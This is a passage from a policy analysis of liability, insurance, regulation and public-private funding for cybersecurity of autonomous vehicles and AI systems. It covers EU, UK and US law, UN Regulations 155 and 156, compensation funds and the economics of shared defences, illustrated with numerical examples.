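The companies could in theory divide these costs by contract, although a pedestrian has no contract with any of them. Suchodolski found that suppliers of autonomous systems usually disclaim all warranties and most damages, and that even sophisticated buyers have trouble changing the terms. In the car industry, the carmakers write the contracts, and their suppliers accept the terms because they want to sell spare parts later. Research that Suchodolski cites found that the carmakers with the most one-sided contracts also took the longest to identify and fix defects.

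### Liability when a criminal causes the harm

The attacker is most to blame, but victims can rarely collect money from a criminal they can't find, so they are more likely to sue the companies that left the system vulnerable. *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles*, a RAND study by Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues (2019), used hypothetical attacks to examine who might have to pay under US law. In one, a hacker steers a military officer's car into a parked jet, and in another, hackers change traffic signals to cause collisions at junctions.

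They concluded that the makers of vehicles, parts and software could all be liable for a criminal's attack, and that existing law could probably deal with small and medium-sized attacks. A company's liability would depend largely on whether it could have foreseen the attack, and therefore on whether it knew that someone had exploited the flaw before. Courts would also compare the cost of a safer design with the harm it would have prevented.

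Suppose a signature check would have cost €2 million (€20 for each of 100,000 cars) and cut the chance of an attack causing €200 million in damage by 5 percentage points. It would have saved €10 million on average, so a court could well find the cars defective without it. If the check would have cut the chance by only half a percentage point, it would have saved €1 million on average, less than it cost, and the maker would have a good defence.

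The emphasis on foreseeability could tempt a company to refuse reports of flaws so that it can later claim it did not know about them. Courts can remove much of that temptation by asking what a careful company would have known.

Suchodolski is more doubtful about product liability as an incentive. Comparing designs quickly becomes a technical argument about whether different code would have stopped the attack. US courts can also ask whether a product was as safe as consumers expect, but few buyers know what to expect from an autonomous system. A maker may escape liability for a flaw by issuing a warning or a patch later, which would reward careless design. Product liability also generally covers injuries and damaged property, but not purely financial losses such as a delivery company's lost revenue for a day.

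These two assessments are compatible. A court may find a way to compensate a victim years after an attack, but that gives engineers little guidance while they design the car.

### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with several of these problems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Cars sold earlier remain under the 1985 directive it replaces.

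Victims have to prove that a product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the maker was careless. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that software developers, including developers of AI systems, count as manufacturers. The makers of a defective product and of its defective component are both liable, according to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*. Under the directive, makers can normally escape liability for defects that arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software they still controlled or a security update they failed to provide. A maker remains in control of a product for as long as it can supply updates.

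Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety when they decide whether a product was defective. If it was, the maker's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because a criminal exploited the defect. The 1985 directive let countries cap a maker's total liability for injuries from identical products with the same defect, at €70 million or more. The new directive has no such option, which could matter a great deal after a fleet-wide attack.

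Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explains that the directive covers harm to people, including injuries and damage to property they use partly for work. A shop that loses a day's trade because taxis are blocking the street can't claim under it. The directive also doesn't cover a taxi company that guards its logins badly, because the company provides a service rather than making a product. Claims in both cases depend on national law.

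In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault when an AI system causes harm. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were split in October 2026 over bringing such rules back.

### The United Kingdom

Britain makes the insurer pay first. Channon and Marson's *The Liability for Cybersecurity Breaches of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* examines how the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 would work after an attack. If an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the victim can claim from the vehicle's insurer without proving fault or a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the carmaker.

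The insurer can also recover money from a policyholder who failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. This is reasonable to expect of a taxi company with technical staff, but a private owner may not know which updates matter. Channon and Marson add that a car may be defective if its maker lets it drive without such an update.

The Act may not cover hacked cars. A vehicle is "driving itself" only if no individual is controlling it, and a hacker who takes control is an individual. However, the government said before the Act passed that it would cover hacked vehicles, and British courts have long protected people whom ordinary drivers injure on purpose. Channon and Marson therefore see a strong case for reading the Act broadly. It seems more likely to cover the stolen-login attack than remote steering, because each taxi would carry out the stop by itself.

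The insurer may struggle to recover its money from the maker. British law is unclear on whether software sent over the air counts as a product. A successful attack doesn't prove a defect, because the law entitles people to reasonable safety, not perfection. The right to claim ends ten years after the product enters the market, and a maker can argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the knowledge of the time. If these defences succeed, the victim still gets paid, but the cost falls on insurers and their customers, and the maker has little reason to change its designs.

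The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation system that makes a named company responsible for how a self-driving vehicle behaves. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. The system should make it easier to identify who has to fix a flaw, though not necessarily who pays for an attack.

### The United States

The United States leaves most of these questions to the states, so victims would rely mainly on state product liability law. Winkelman and colleagues point out that states differ on whether victims could also sue a public body whose insecure traffic lights let the attacker in.

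Stanley, Grisé and Anderson (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Future of Auto Insurance*, drew on interviews with 43 experts from 35 organisations. They expect liability to move gradually from drivers to manufacturers as driving becomes automated. The shift will be slow partly because insurers, unlike carmakers, already have the staff to settle claims from huge numbers of minor crashes. That conclusion is plausible, though it suits the insurance companies that helped fund the study.

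Stanley and colleagues also expect that fleet operators may insure themselves and pursue manufacturers when a car is at fault. The taxi company could then pay an injured pedestrian and reclaim the money from the carmaker, as a British insurer can under the 2018 Act. It would be better at this than a private owner, because it has lawyers, engineers and data from 1,000 identical cars.

### When a company can't pay

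How liability affects a security budget depends on how much the company would really lose. The stolen-login attack costs the taxi company €50 million and other people €150 million. If the company had to pay the full €200 million, it would spend €2.66 million a year on security, which is the best amount for society.

The law may not make the company pay for all the harm to other people. Suppose €60 million of that harm is injury and property damage, and the other €90 million is lost trade and traffic delays, which victims can't claim for. The company would then expect to lose €110 million.

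The company could also run out of money. If it can pay only €120 million before going bankrupt, its owners have no financial reason to worry about any loss beyond that. Using the earlier formula, its best budget is

z = (√(2 × 0.1 × 120) − 1)/2 = (4.899 − 1)/2 ≈ 1.95,

or €1.95 million. The last column of the table compares the total cost to society, meaning the security budget plus everyone's expected losses, with the total under full liability.

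| What the company expects to lose in an attack | Security budget | Remaining risk | Extra cost to society a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million: no liability to others | €1.08 million | 3.16% | €1.58 million |
| €110 million: liable for injury and property damage only | €1.85 million | 2.13% | €0.28 million |
| €120 million: fully liable, but then bankrupt | €1.95 million | 2.04% | €0.21 million |
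| €200 million: fully liable and able to pay | €2.66 million | 1.58% | – |

Partial liability brings most of the benefit, because the first increases in spending reduce the risk the most. It does much less for the victims, because the company has lost €50 million of its own by the time it goes bankrupt, leaving €70 million to meet claims of €150 million.

The problem is worse with smaller companies. A company that could pay only €50 million would spend no more on security if it were fully liable than if it were not liable at all. A large company could also put its taxis into a subsidiary with few assets. A city can guard against both by requiring minimum capital or insurance before it issues a permit.

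### Making an AI provider liable

The taxi company rents the language model that answers passengers' messages, and a government might make the provider liable for the language model's errors. Tsoy considers this in an appendix to the October 2026 model of a provider that serves several competing companies. If the law only moves part of an existing liability from those companies to the provider, the provider recovers the cost through higher fees, and neither safety spending nor profits change.

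Suppose the model's errors cost the taxi company €100,000 a year and a new law makes the provider pay half. If the provider raises its annual fee by €50,000, neither company is better or worse off than before the law.

Liability for harm that neither company paid for before makes preventing errors more valuable, but it also makes the service less profitable, so companies provide less of it and gain less from making it safer. In Tsoy's model, safety spending rises or falls with the room for profit on each unit of service multiplied by the cost of the errors that safety work could prevent.

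Suppose these are 50 cents and 2 cents, so the product is 100. If new liability adds 1 cent of preventable cost and 1 cent that no safety work can remove, the product becomes 49 × 3 = 147 and safety spending rises. If it adds half a cent of preventable cost and 20 cents of unpreventable cost, the product becomes 30 × 2.5 = 75 and spending falls. A government that wants more safety should therefore concentrate liability on harms the provider can prevent.

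The model leaves out catastrophes and customers who go bankrupt. If an attack through the language model could ruin the taxi company, making a richer provider liable too would put more money at stake, and higher fees would not simply cancel the effect.

### UN Regulations 155 and 156

Governments can also require security measures before anything goes wrong, which works even when a company couldn't pay for the damage afterwards. UN Regulation No. 155 requires a carmaker to have a cybersecurity management system, a set of documented processes for finding, reducing and monitoring risks throughout a vehicle's life. An approval authority inspects the system and certifies it for up to three years. The carmaker must then show, for each type of vehicle, that it has assessed the risks, put defences in place and tested them. It must also watch for attacks on cars in use and report to the authority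 at least once a year.

UN Regulation No. 156 sets similar rules for software updates. Manufacturers must know which software each car has, protect updates from tampering and check that each update will work safely before releasing it.

The EU has applied these rules to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. As a result, Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan and most versions of the 718 Boxster and Cayman in the EU, and Volkswagen ended the Up and an older version of the Transporter van. These models' electronics predated the rules, and the companies decided that a redesign would cost too much so late in the models' lives. A €50 million redesign, for example, would add €100 to the cost of each car in a new range of 500,000, but €5,000 to each of the last 10,000 cars in an old one.

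The withdrawals show that the rules have force, but they do not show that the cars were dangerous. An old car with few wireless connections may be harder to attack than a new one that complies. Cars of the withdrawn models that were already on the road also stayed in use with their electronics unchanged.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software more generally, from baby monitors to phone apps. It excludes products made only for defence and products with their own security rules, including vehicles that need type approval, medical devices, certified aircraft equipment and marine equipment. The Act therefore doesn't cover the taxis, but it does cover the warehouse robots and much of the software that a similar company might buy.

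The first duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the deadlines. When a maker learns that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month. These deadlines don't apply to a flaw that a researcher has reported but nobody has exploited.

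Most of the other duties begin in December 2027. Makers will have to design their products securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties target the basic failures, such as Unitree's missing ownership check, where the evidence of underinvestment is strongest.

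When the Commission proposed the Act in 2022, it estimated that companies would spend up to €29 billion on compliance, about 2 per cent of the €1,485 billion turnover in the products concerned. It expected the Act to cut companies' losses from security incidents by €180 billion to €290 billion a year. The Commission was arguing for its own proposal, and the savings are harder to estimate than the costs because they depend on how many attacks the measures stop. But even a sixth of the lower savings figure would cover the compliance cost within a year.

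### The case against mandates

Industry groups object that attackers change their methods faster than governments change their rules. Suchodolski quotes a US telecoms trade association which argues that rigid requirements make companies follow obsolete rules instead of dealing with current threats. For example, a law that required one signature method would endanger systems if someone broke that method, because companies would still have to use it.

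Regulation No. 155 partly avoids this problem by requiring processes and leaving the choice of technology to the manufacturer. Suchodolski recommends something similar for transport in the United States. Companies would have to submit cybersecurity plans for review if an attack on their products could threaten lives or critical infrastructure, but regulators wouldn't dictate a technical solution. But it is easier for a company to comply only on paper when a rule covers processes.

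The fleet example suggests this is a serious risk. With no rule and no liability, the company's spending and everyone's expected losses add up to €7.41 million a year. If a rule makes the company spend €2.66 million and all of that buys protection, the total falls to €5.82 million. But if half of the €2.66 million goes on documents that stop no attacks, the total rises to €8.12 million, and society would be better off without the rule.

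A rule that is merely too strict does less harm. The regulator could demand up to about €5.8 million of effective spending before the total exceeded €7.41 million. Regulators therefore have good reason to put more effort into testing defences than into calculating the perfect budget.

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety level never reduces total safety spending, unless it is so strict that the provider leaves the market or its customers stop using the model. But this result assumes perfect enforcement, which box-ticking undermines.

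Complying with regulations can also reduce a manufacturer's liability. Channon and Marson note that English courts consider regulatory approval when deciding whether a product was defective. A manufacturer that met an outdated rule might therefore avoid paying for a flaw it knew about. A government can reduce this risk by stating in the law that the rule is a minimum and that compliance is not a complete defence.

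### What insurers can price

Insurance can address the problem of limited assets, because a company with €200 million of cover can pay €200 million. It can also encourage prevention if careful companies pay lower premiums. Suppose the taxi company's premium always equals its remaining risk multiplied by €200 million. Each improvement in security then saves the company as much in premiums as it saves everyone in expected losses, so the company would choose to spend €2.66 million on security. Its premium would be €3.16 million a year.

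If the premium stayed the same whatever the company did, the company would have no financial reason to spend on security. Taking less care because someone else will cover the loss is called moral hazard. Insurers limit it by inspecting a company's defences, setting conditions and leaving the company to pay the first part of any loss. All of these measures require the insurer to tell good security from bad, which is as hard for insurers as for other buyers.

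Insurers are good at pricing losses that are common and mostly independent, such as car theft. Suppose each of the 1,000 taxis has a 1 per cent chance a year of an attack that costs €100,000. If the attacks are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, totalling €1 million. It would receive more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500, so it could safely hold €2 million to pay them.

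A single flaw with a 1 per cent chance a year of letting someone attack all 1,000 cars causes the same average loss of €1 million a year. But the insurer would pay nothing in most years and €100 million in the year of the attack, so it needs €100 million available at all times. If keeping money in reserve costs 6 per cent a year, the €99 million beyond the premium adds about €5.9 million, and the cover costs nearly €7 million a year instead of just over €1 million.

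Insurers normally share large risks with reinsurers, which insure insurers. This works badly for shared software, because a reinsurer that covers ten fleets with the same driving software could face claims from all ten on the same day. Abuelenin argues in *Cybersecurity Breaches in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* that existing regulation and insurance don't fully deal with such events.

In 2018, Suchodolski found that standard clauses in marine and aviation policies excluded cyberattacks. Car insurers were preparing to cover ransom demands, theft and identity theft, but the policies described at the time didn't appear to cover injuries from a hacked car. Insurers said they had too few records of attacks to calculate prices, and feared that one attack could bring a catastrophic number of claims.

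The cyber insurance market has grown since then, but insurers still avoid covering the worst attacks. Since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. A taxi company with such a policy could face a long dispute over who attacked it. Before relying on insurance, it should check whether its policy covers injuries to other people, an attack on the whole fleet, and an attack by an unknown group that may have worked for a state.

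### A state-backed compensation fund

Channon and Marson want victims to be able to claim from a national body. Britain already has a model for this in the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. Insurers pay for it through a levy, which they pass on to their customers. Channon and Marson propose a similar agreement for hacked vehicles when the total damage is fairly low. For expensive attacks they propose a government-backed guarantee fund, as Channon explains in Pinnace (2021), *Who Pays if Self-Driving Cars Are Hacked?*

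The cost of the attack, not the number of vehicles, would determine which scheme applied. This is sensible because a single car steered into a crowd could do more harm than a few cars made to brake. Winkelman and colleagues suggest that the US government consider a different arrangement, a reinsurance backstop. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because of similar fears that insurers couldn't cover the losses.

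With a fund, victims wouldn't have to find the hacker, prove a defect in complicated software or rely on the taxi company staying solvent. But how well the fund protected them would depend on its terms. One of the two authors has criticised the Bureau's existing agreements for giving victims of uninsured drivers less protection than victims of insured ones.

The main weakness of a compensation fund is moral hazard. Channon argues that making manufacturers compensate the victims of mass hacking would seriously disrupt innovation, and that a fund would remove this burden. But the burden also gives companies a reason to prevent attacks. If the fund paid all €150 million of other people's losses and recovered none of it, the taxi company would again bear only its own €50 million loss. It would cut its security budget from €2.66 million to €1.08 million, and the risk of an attack would double.

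A fund can compensate victims without removing companies' incentive to secure their systems. It could pay victims quickly and then recover as much as possible from the companies responsible. If the taxi company could still lose up to €120 million, it would spend €1.95 million on security. The loan guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover, by contrast, supported the company that had been attacked.

The fund could also charge the company each year for the €80 million that the company couldn't pay. With no security spending and a 10 per cent risk, the charge would be €8 million a year. With a security budget of €2.66 million, it would fall to €1.26 million. The company would then face the cost of the whole €200 million, partly as possible losses and partly as the annual charge, so it would choose the budget that is best for society.

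To set this charge, the fund would have to estimate each company's risk, but it would have no better records of past attacks than insurers do. It could start with things it can test, such as how quickly the company installs urgent patches and how many cars one stolen login can stop. It should also refuse to pay ransoms, because criminals would demand more from a fleet operator if they knew a government would pay.

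Channon and Marson's concern about innovation still deserves some weight. If driverless taxis prevent many serious crashes, delaying them also leads to deaths. Few companies could prevent an attack by a foreign state, so taxpayers might reasonably cover part of the loss from these rare attacks above a high threshold, such as the €120 million the taxi company can pay itself. But concern about innovation does not justify excusing a carmaker from paying for an attack that a cheap signature check would have stopped.

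## Sharing the cost through public-private partnerships

Some defences protect so many people that no single company will buy them, even if the law makes it pay for much of the harm it causes. The taxi company, for example, won't launch its own navigation satellites, and it has no power to investigate foreign spies. Government can take on part of such work through a public-private partnership, a lasting agreement with companies to share the cost, risk and control of a task.

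### A test for public money

A defence deserves public money if people outside the companies benefit from it, the companies wouldn't fund it on their own, and government can supply it or pay for it more cheaply than anyone else. A signature check on new software protects pedestrians, and some makers have left it out, but it doesn't qualify because a law can require it at almost no cost to taxpayers.

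| Defence | Who benefits besides the companies | Would companies fund it alone? | What government can do more cheaply | Sensible split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed navigation signals | Everyone near a vehicle that uses them | No | Sign the signals of satellites it already owns | Public pays for the signal, companies for receivers |
| Threat intelligence | Customers and neighbours of every company warned | Only for reports of their own incidents | Pass on what its agencies already know | Public pays for the agencies, companies for their own exchange |
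| Shared test sites | Road users, if the tests lead to repairs | Often, through fees | Lend land or carry the early risk | Users pay by the day, with a public loan or guarantee |
| Research | Anyone who can use the results | Too little, because rivals can copy it | Fund work that no one company can profit from | Public grants with open results |
| Defence against states | The whole country | Only as far as it protects their own business | Counterintelligence, staff vetting, secure sites | Companies pay for protection against criminals, and government supplies the rest |

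A signed navigation signal is close to a public good, which is something that people can use without leaving less for others and that no one can easily be stopped from using. Galileo's signatures cost the same to broadcast whether one receiver checks them or a million do. The European Union could have encrypted the service and charged for it, but some taxis and ships would then have gone without it and endangered other people when they went off course.

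Once an agency has collected intelligence, it can share it at little extra cost. If it learns that a gang is selling logins for taxi control centres, it can warn every fleet in the country with a few phone calls. No taxi company could collect that information itself. Companies can exchange reports of their own incidents without a subsidy, although they may want legal protection first.

A test site is different because its owner can turn away anyone who doesn't pay. Suppose a shielded hall for jamming tests costs €1 million a year to run and is open for 200 days. If every day is booked at €5,000, the fees cover the cost, and a company that needs ten days pays €50,000 instead of building its own hall. In the first years, however, customers may book only 100 days, leaving the hall with a loss of €500,000 a year. A public guarantee against that loss would do more good than a permanent grant.

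Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, says his association wants companies with good security practices to receive incentives such as government contracts, tax relief and protection from liability. Only companies that pass a certified risk assessment would qualify, and the incentives would have to be large enough to change how companies behave.

His proposal for grants to small operators fits the test best. He thinks these operators are willing to secure their systems but lack the capital. Where an attacker can enter through the weakest participant, the grants also benefit larger companies and their customers. Protection from liability is harder to defend, because if a protected company's taxis injure someone, the injured person bears the loss. The protection looks free because it never appears in a government budget.

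### Splitting the bill among four fleets

Suppose four companies each run 1,000 taxis in different cities. Each has the same losses and €1.08 million security budget as the company in the earlier example. Each year, each company has a 3.16 per cent chance of suffering the attack that stops its whole fleet. A shared defence, such as a joint team that searches their software for flaws and watches for stolen logins, would cost €3 million a year and cut each fleet's risk by 1.16 percentage points, to 2 per cent.

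An attack costs the company €50 million, so each company gains 0.0116 × €50 million, or €0.58 million a year, from the defence. Together the four companies gain €2.32 million, which is less than the €3 million the defence costs, so they won't buy it. But each attack also costs other people €150 million, so those people gain 0.0116 × €150 million × 4, or €6.96 million. The defence is worth €9.28 million to everyone combined, but it goes ahead only if the public pays at least €3 million − €2.32 million = €0.68 million.

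| Public share | Each company pays | Each company's net gain | Outsiders' gain after paying the public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0.75 million | −€0.17 million | None, because the companies refuse |
| €0.68 million | €0.58 million | €0 | €6.28 million |
| €1 million | €0.50 million | €0.08 million | €5.96 million |
| €2.25 million | €0.19 million | €0.39 million | €4.71 million |
| €3 million | €0 | €0.58 million | €3.96 million |

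Any public share between €0.68 million and €3 million leaves neither side worse off. A share of €2.25 million would divide the cost in proportion to the benefits, three-quarters of which go to outsiders, but it would give the companies €1.57 million more than they need to take part, which taxpayers could spend on something else. A share of about €1 million seems better, because it still gives each company a small incentive to sign.

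### Why companies understate their gain

The defence is worth €0.58 million to each company, but the government doesn't know this. If it asks each company what the defence is worth and charges that amount, a company that answers €0.30 million saves €0.28 million a year and gets the same protection. If all four companies do this, they pay €1.2 million and the public has to pay the remaining €1.8 million. If the government refuses to pay more than €0.68 million, the project is €1.12 million short and everyone loses a defence worth three times its cost.

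Economists have designed payment rules under which each company does best by reporting honestly what a defence is worth to it. Under the best-known rule, the Clarke tax, a company pays only if its report changes the decision, and it then pays the amount everyone else loses from the change. The tax would work badly here because the gain to outsiders is enough to justify the defence whatever the companies report. No report would change the decision, so the tax would raise no money.

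The government could instead make a single offer to pay €1 million if all four companies sign by a set date. Each company then knows that it would lose the defence by refusing. But the companies also know that the public stands to gain almost €6 million, so they may doubt that the government would abandon the defence if one of them refused.

A fee attached to the permit to operate would be harder to avoid. At €500 a car, 4,000 cars would raise €2 million. The government could use fares, fleet size and penetration test results to estimate the gain, instead of asking anyone what the defence is worth. The fee would be crude, because a fleet with weak defences may gain more per car than a well-protected one. If the government set it too high, it would simply be a tax, but at €500 a car each company would still gain €80,000 more than it paid.

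### Five partnerships compared

Governments and companies have tried several ways of dividing the work. Most of the examples below cover general computer security, because few partnerships exist for autonomous machines alone.

| Partnership | Who pays | Who decides | What resulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge (United States, 2023–2025) | Government, with credits from AI companies | DARPA, which set the tasks and the scoring | Seven systems for finding and repairing flaws, and about 100 real flaws found |
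| EU cybersecurity partnership (2016–2020) | EU and industry, planned at one to three | The European Commission, with advice from an industry-led association | More than €500 million of EU research money; the added private spending is unclear |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research (UK, from 2024) | Government first, with industry invited to add money | Government agencies and research partners | Research under way; too early to judge |
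| Auto-ISAC (United States, from 2015) | Members, through fees | The members' board | Shared warnings and guides to good practice |
| Project Glasswing (from April 2026) | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic, which chooses who takes part | Early access to a powerful model for selected defenders |

DARPA paid for results through its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built AI systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Hospitals and power companies depend on this software, but no single user has much reason to pay for checking it. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million, and teams had to agree to release their systems before accepting a prize or competing in the final.

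*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that a repair earned up to six points, while proof that a flaw existed earned at most two, because a repair saves developers more time. Late answers earned less, and a system that was often wrong lost part of its score. Of the 42 teams that entered, seven reached the final, where each had a cloud computing budget of $85,000.

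The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the software for the final. The systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. The private companies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models.

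The follow-up is more informative because it involved real flaws, which are harder to count than planted ones. The organisers offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux and Android, and had earned $830,000 (Cybersecurity Dive). Counting all the prizes, the public paid about $300,000 for each of the roughly 100 real flaws. That would be poor value if the work had ended there, but the teams are still finding flaws and other people can now run the systems.

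Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools than companies were to develop them. Theori, the security company that came third in DARPA's contest, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with fewer than five operators. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work on their equipment, and others couldn't get permission to use them. The main success was a project with the US health department on medical devices, where the company Trail of Bits worked closely with healthcare providers and their suppliers. If DARPA ran a similar contest for vehicles, it would need to budget for engineers to fit the tools to each manufacturer's systems.

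To attract private money, the European Union signed a contract on 5 July 2016 with the European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO), an association created for the purpose (ANSSI's *A driving force of the European Public Private Partnership on cybersecurity*, 2016). ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, had a seat on ECSO's board, so the association wasn't purely an industry body. The EU planned to invest up to €450 million from its research budget over four years and expected companies to invest three times as much (ECSO's *EU Cybersecurity Public-Private Partnership*). The European Commission (2016) expected a total of €1.8 billion by 2020.

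In April 2019, *Cybersecurity PPP & ECSO Strategic Research Innovation Agenda* (Cascella, 2019) reported for ECSO that the EU would invest more than €500 million, and that companies had invested five times the public amount in the first year. These figures don't establish that the partnership caused the private spending. Suppose the EU invested €450 million and companies invested the planned €1,350 million, but companies would have invested €1,000 million anyway. Each public euro would then have brought in 78 cents of new private money, rather than the three euros suggested by the totals.

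ECSO represents organisations that can receive the grants, so it has a reason to prefer the higher figure. The European Court of Auditors reviewed EU cybersecurity policy as a whole and found that investment had been low and fragmented, and that officials rarely measured outcomes. Without a record of what companies spent beforehand, nobody can work out how much the €450 million added.

The British government announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024 with about £8 million of public money, and invited companies to contribute later. Its partners include GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency), the National Cyber Security Centre and several universities. Paying first lets the government start work before companies have agreed how much each will contribute, but it weakens the government's bargaining position, because companies can wait to see what they will get for free.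 The laboratory should ask each new partner for a budget from before the partner joined.

Carmakers pay membership fees to fund Auto-ISAC, a centre where they and their suppliers warn one another about threats. They formed it in August 2015, shortly after the Jeep demonstration, but had begun planning it earlier. Government agencies exchange information with the centre but don't run it. This probably makes members more willing to admit problems, since they aren't reporting to a regulator, but it also means outsiders can't see whether a warning led to a repair. Because members already fund the centre, it needs intelligence from the government more than money.

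Project Glasswing's design included no public funding. Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos Preview model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws for general release, so it gave selected organisations access to secure their software first. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, and it also gets some value from the publicity, but it could act within weeks without needing a legislature to approve a budget.

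Anthropic also chose who could take part, and it can change or end the programme at any time. A taxi company that wasn't chosen has no right to join. DARPA's contest took two years, but it produced tools that companies can use without needing one company's permission. Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that these tools are much cheaper to run, and that a company could spend $50,000 or more on Claude and find only trivial bugs. Because Trail of Bits makes one of these tools, the taxi company should test both Claude and a DARPA tool on a sample of its own code before believing either side.

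### The case for public money to reach SL5

The largest proposal for new partnerships concerns AI developers. In their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues argue that developers can reach SL4 with their own money but need government help to reach SL5, the level that should stop the most capable states. Their main reasons are that SL5 requires powers companies lack, such as running sites with classified protection and investigating foreign spies, and that it gets more expensive with each layer while much of the benefit goes to the country rather than the company.

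For example, companies lack the government's power to vet staff thoroughly. An ordinary employer can check criminal records and past jobs. A government security clearance also covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, and false answers can bring legal penalties. A developer that spends heavily on locks and encryption can still hire a spy. Gekker and colleagues report that North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities, and that a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

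The agenda proposes giving developers access to secure computing sites linked to the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, which already protect nuclear material. Government hackers could attack the developers' defences with methods that private testers can't copy. The government could also pay for shared facilities, offer tax relief, or promise to buy from developers that reach a verified security level. Some of the authors work for organisations that might benefit from these measures.

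Three of the 12 authors work for Irregular, and two of them co-founded the company and own shares in it. Their disclosure lists public-private partnerships among the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the agenda's rankings. RAND asked independent reviewers to check the method and recommendations for bias.

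The rankings don't appear skewed in favour of partnerships. Experts ranked partnerships sixth for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which counts difficulty and coordination as costs. Only 14 people took part in the scoring workshop, so a few different participants might have changed the order.

The argument about external costs is sound whoever makes it. The argument about government powers establishes that government has to supply part of SL5, but not that taxpayers have to pay for it. Britain's Civil Nuclear Constabulary, an armed police force that guards nuclear sites, gets most of its money from the companies that operate those sites. AI developers could pay for vetting and secure sites in the same way.

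Whether developers would pay for SL5 themselves depends on how much they stand to lose. Suppose SL5 costs a developer $200 million a year and cuts the annual chance that a state steals its model from 5 to 2 per cent. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $10 billion, SL5 saves the developer an expected $60 million a year and everyone else $300 million. The public would have to pay at least $140 million of the annual cost. If a theft would cost the developer $7 billion, its expected saving is $210 million a year, and it should pay for SL5 itself.

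These figures are invented, and the agenda's chapter on partnerships doesn't estimate the cost of SL5. The developer knows far more than the government about how much money the developer would lose if a model were stolen, and has the same reason as the taxi companies to give a low estimate. A government could check that estimate against what the developer tells investors its models are worth.

Pendleton and colleagues note that companies are expected to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. They think the build-up has enough momentum to absorb the cost of making it more resilient, if the work starts before changes become too expensive. That favours early public spending on things only government can provide, with developers paying for most of the rest.

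### Critical-infrastructure status and the White House task force

The United States is debating another form of help, which is to designate AI as critical infrastructure. The government already recognises 16 such sectors, including energy, water and transport. A report by the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes adding AI, from model weights to chips and data centres. Johnson (2026) writes in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the status gives companies access to federal incident response, security software and threat intelligence, often for free.

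Of these services, threat intelligence passes the test for public money, but security software is harder to justify because a large AI developer can buy it. Officials also use critical-infrastructure status to decide where limited resources go, so free help for rich developers could leave less for a small water company. The government could avoid this by charging according to a company's revenue.

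The report recommends that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lead the work because it already handles eight other sectors. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that choosing a lead agency would start a turf war. He added that the space and cloud computing industries have asked for the same status.

In October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force also agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure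 as one of three subjects (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports, based on a White House account, that the group's first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. One of the group's leaders will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems. That is useful and fairly cheap, but SL5 would need many years of funding, which only Congress can approve.

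CISA has been missing from the public plans. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. In *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), published in late November, the White House promises a coordinated effort across the administration. A taxi company attacked by a foreign state would want something more specific, ideally a single office with a phone number it could call.

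### Contract terms that answer the objections

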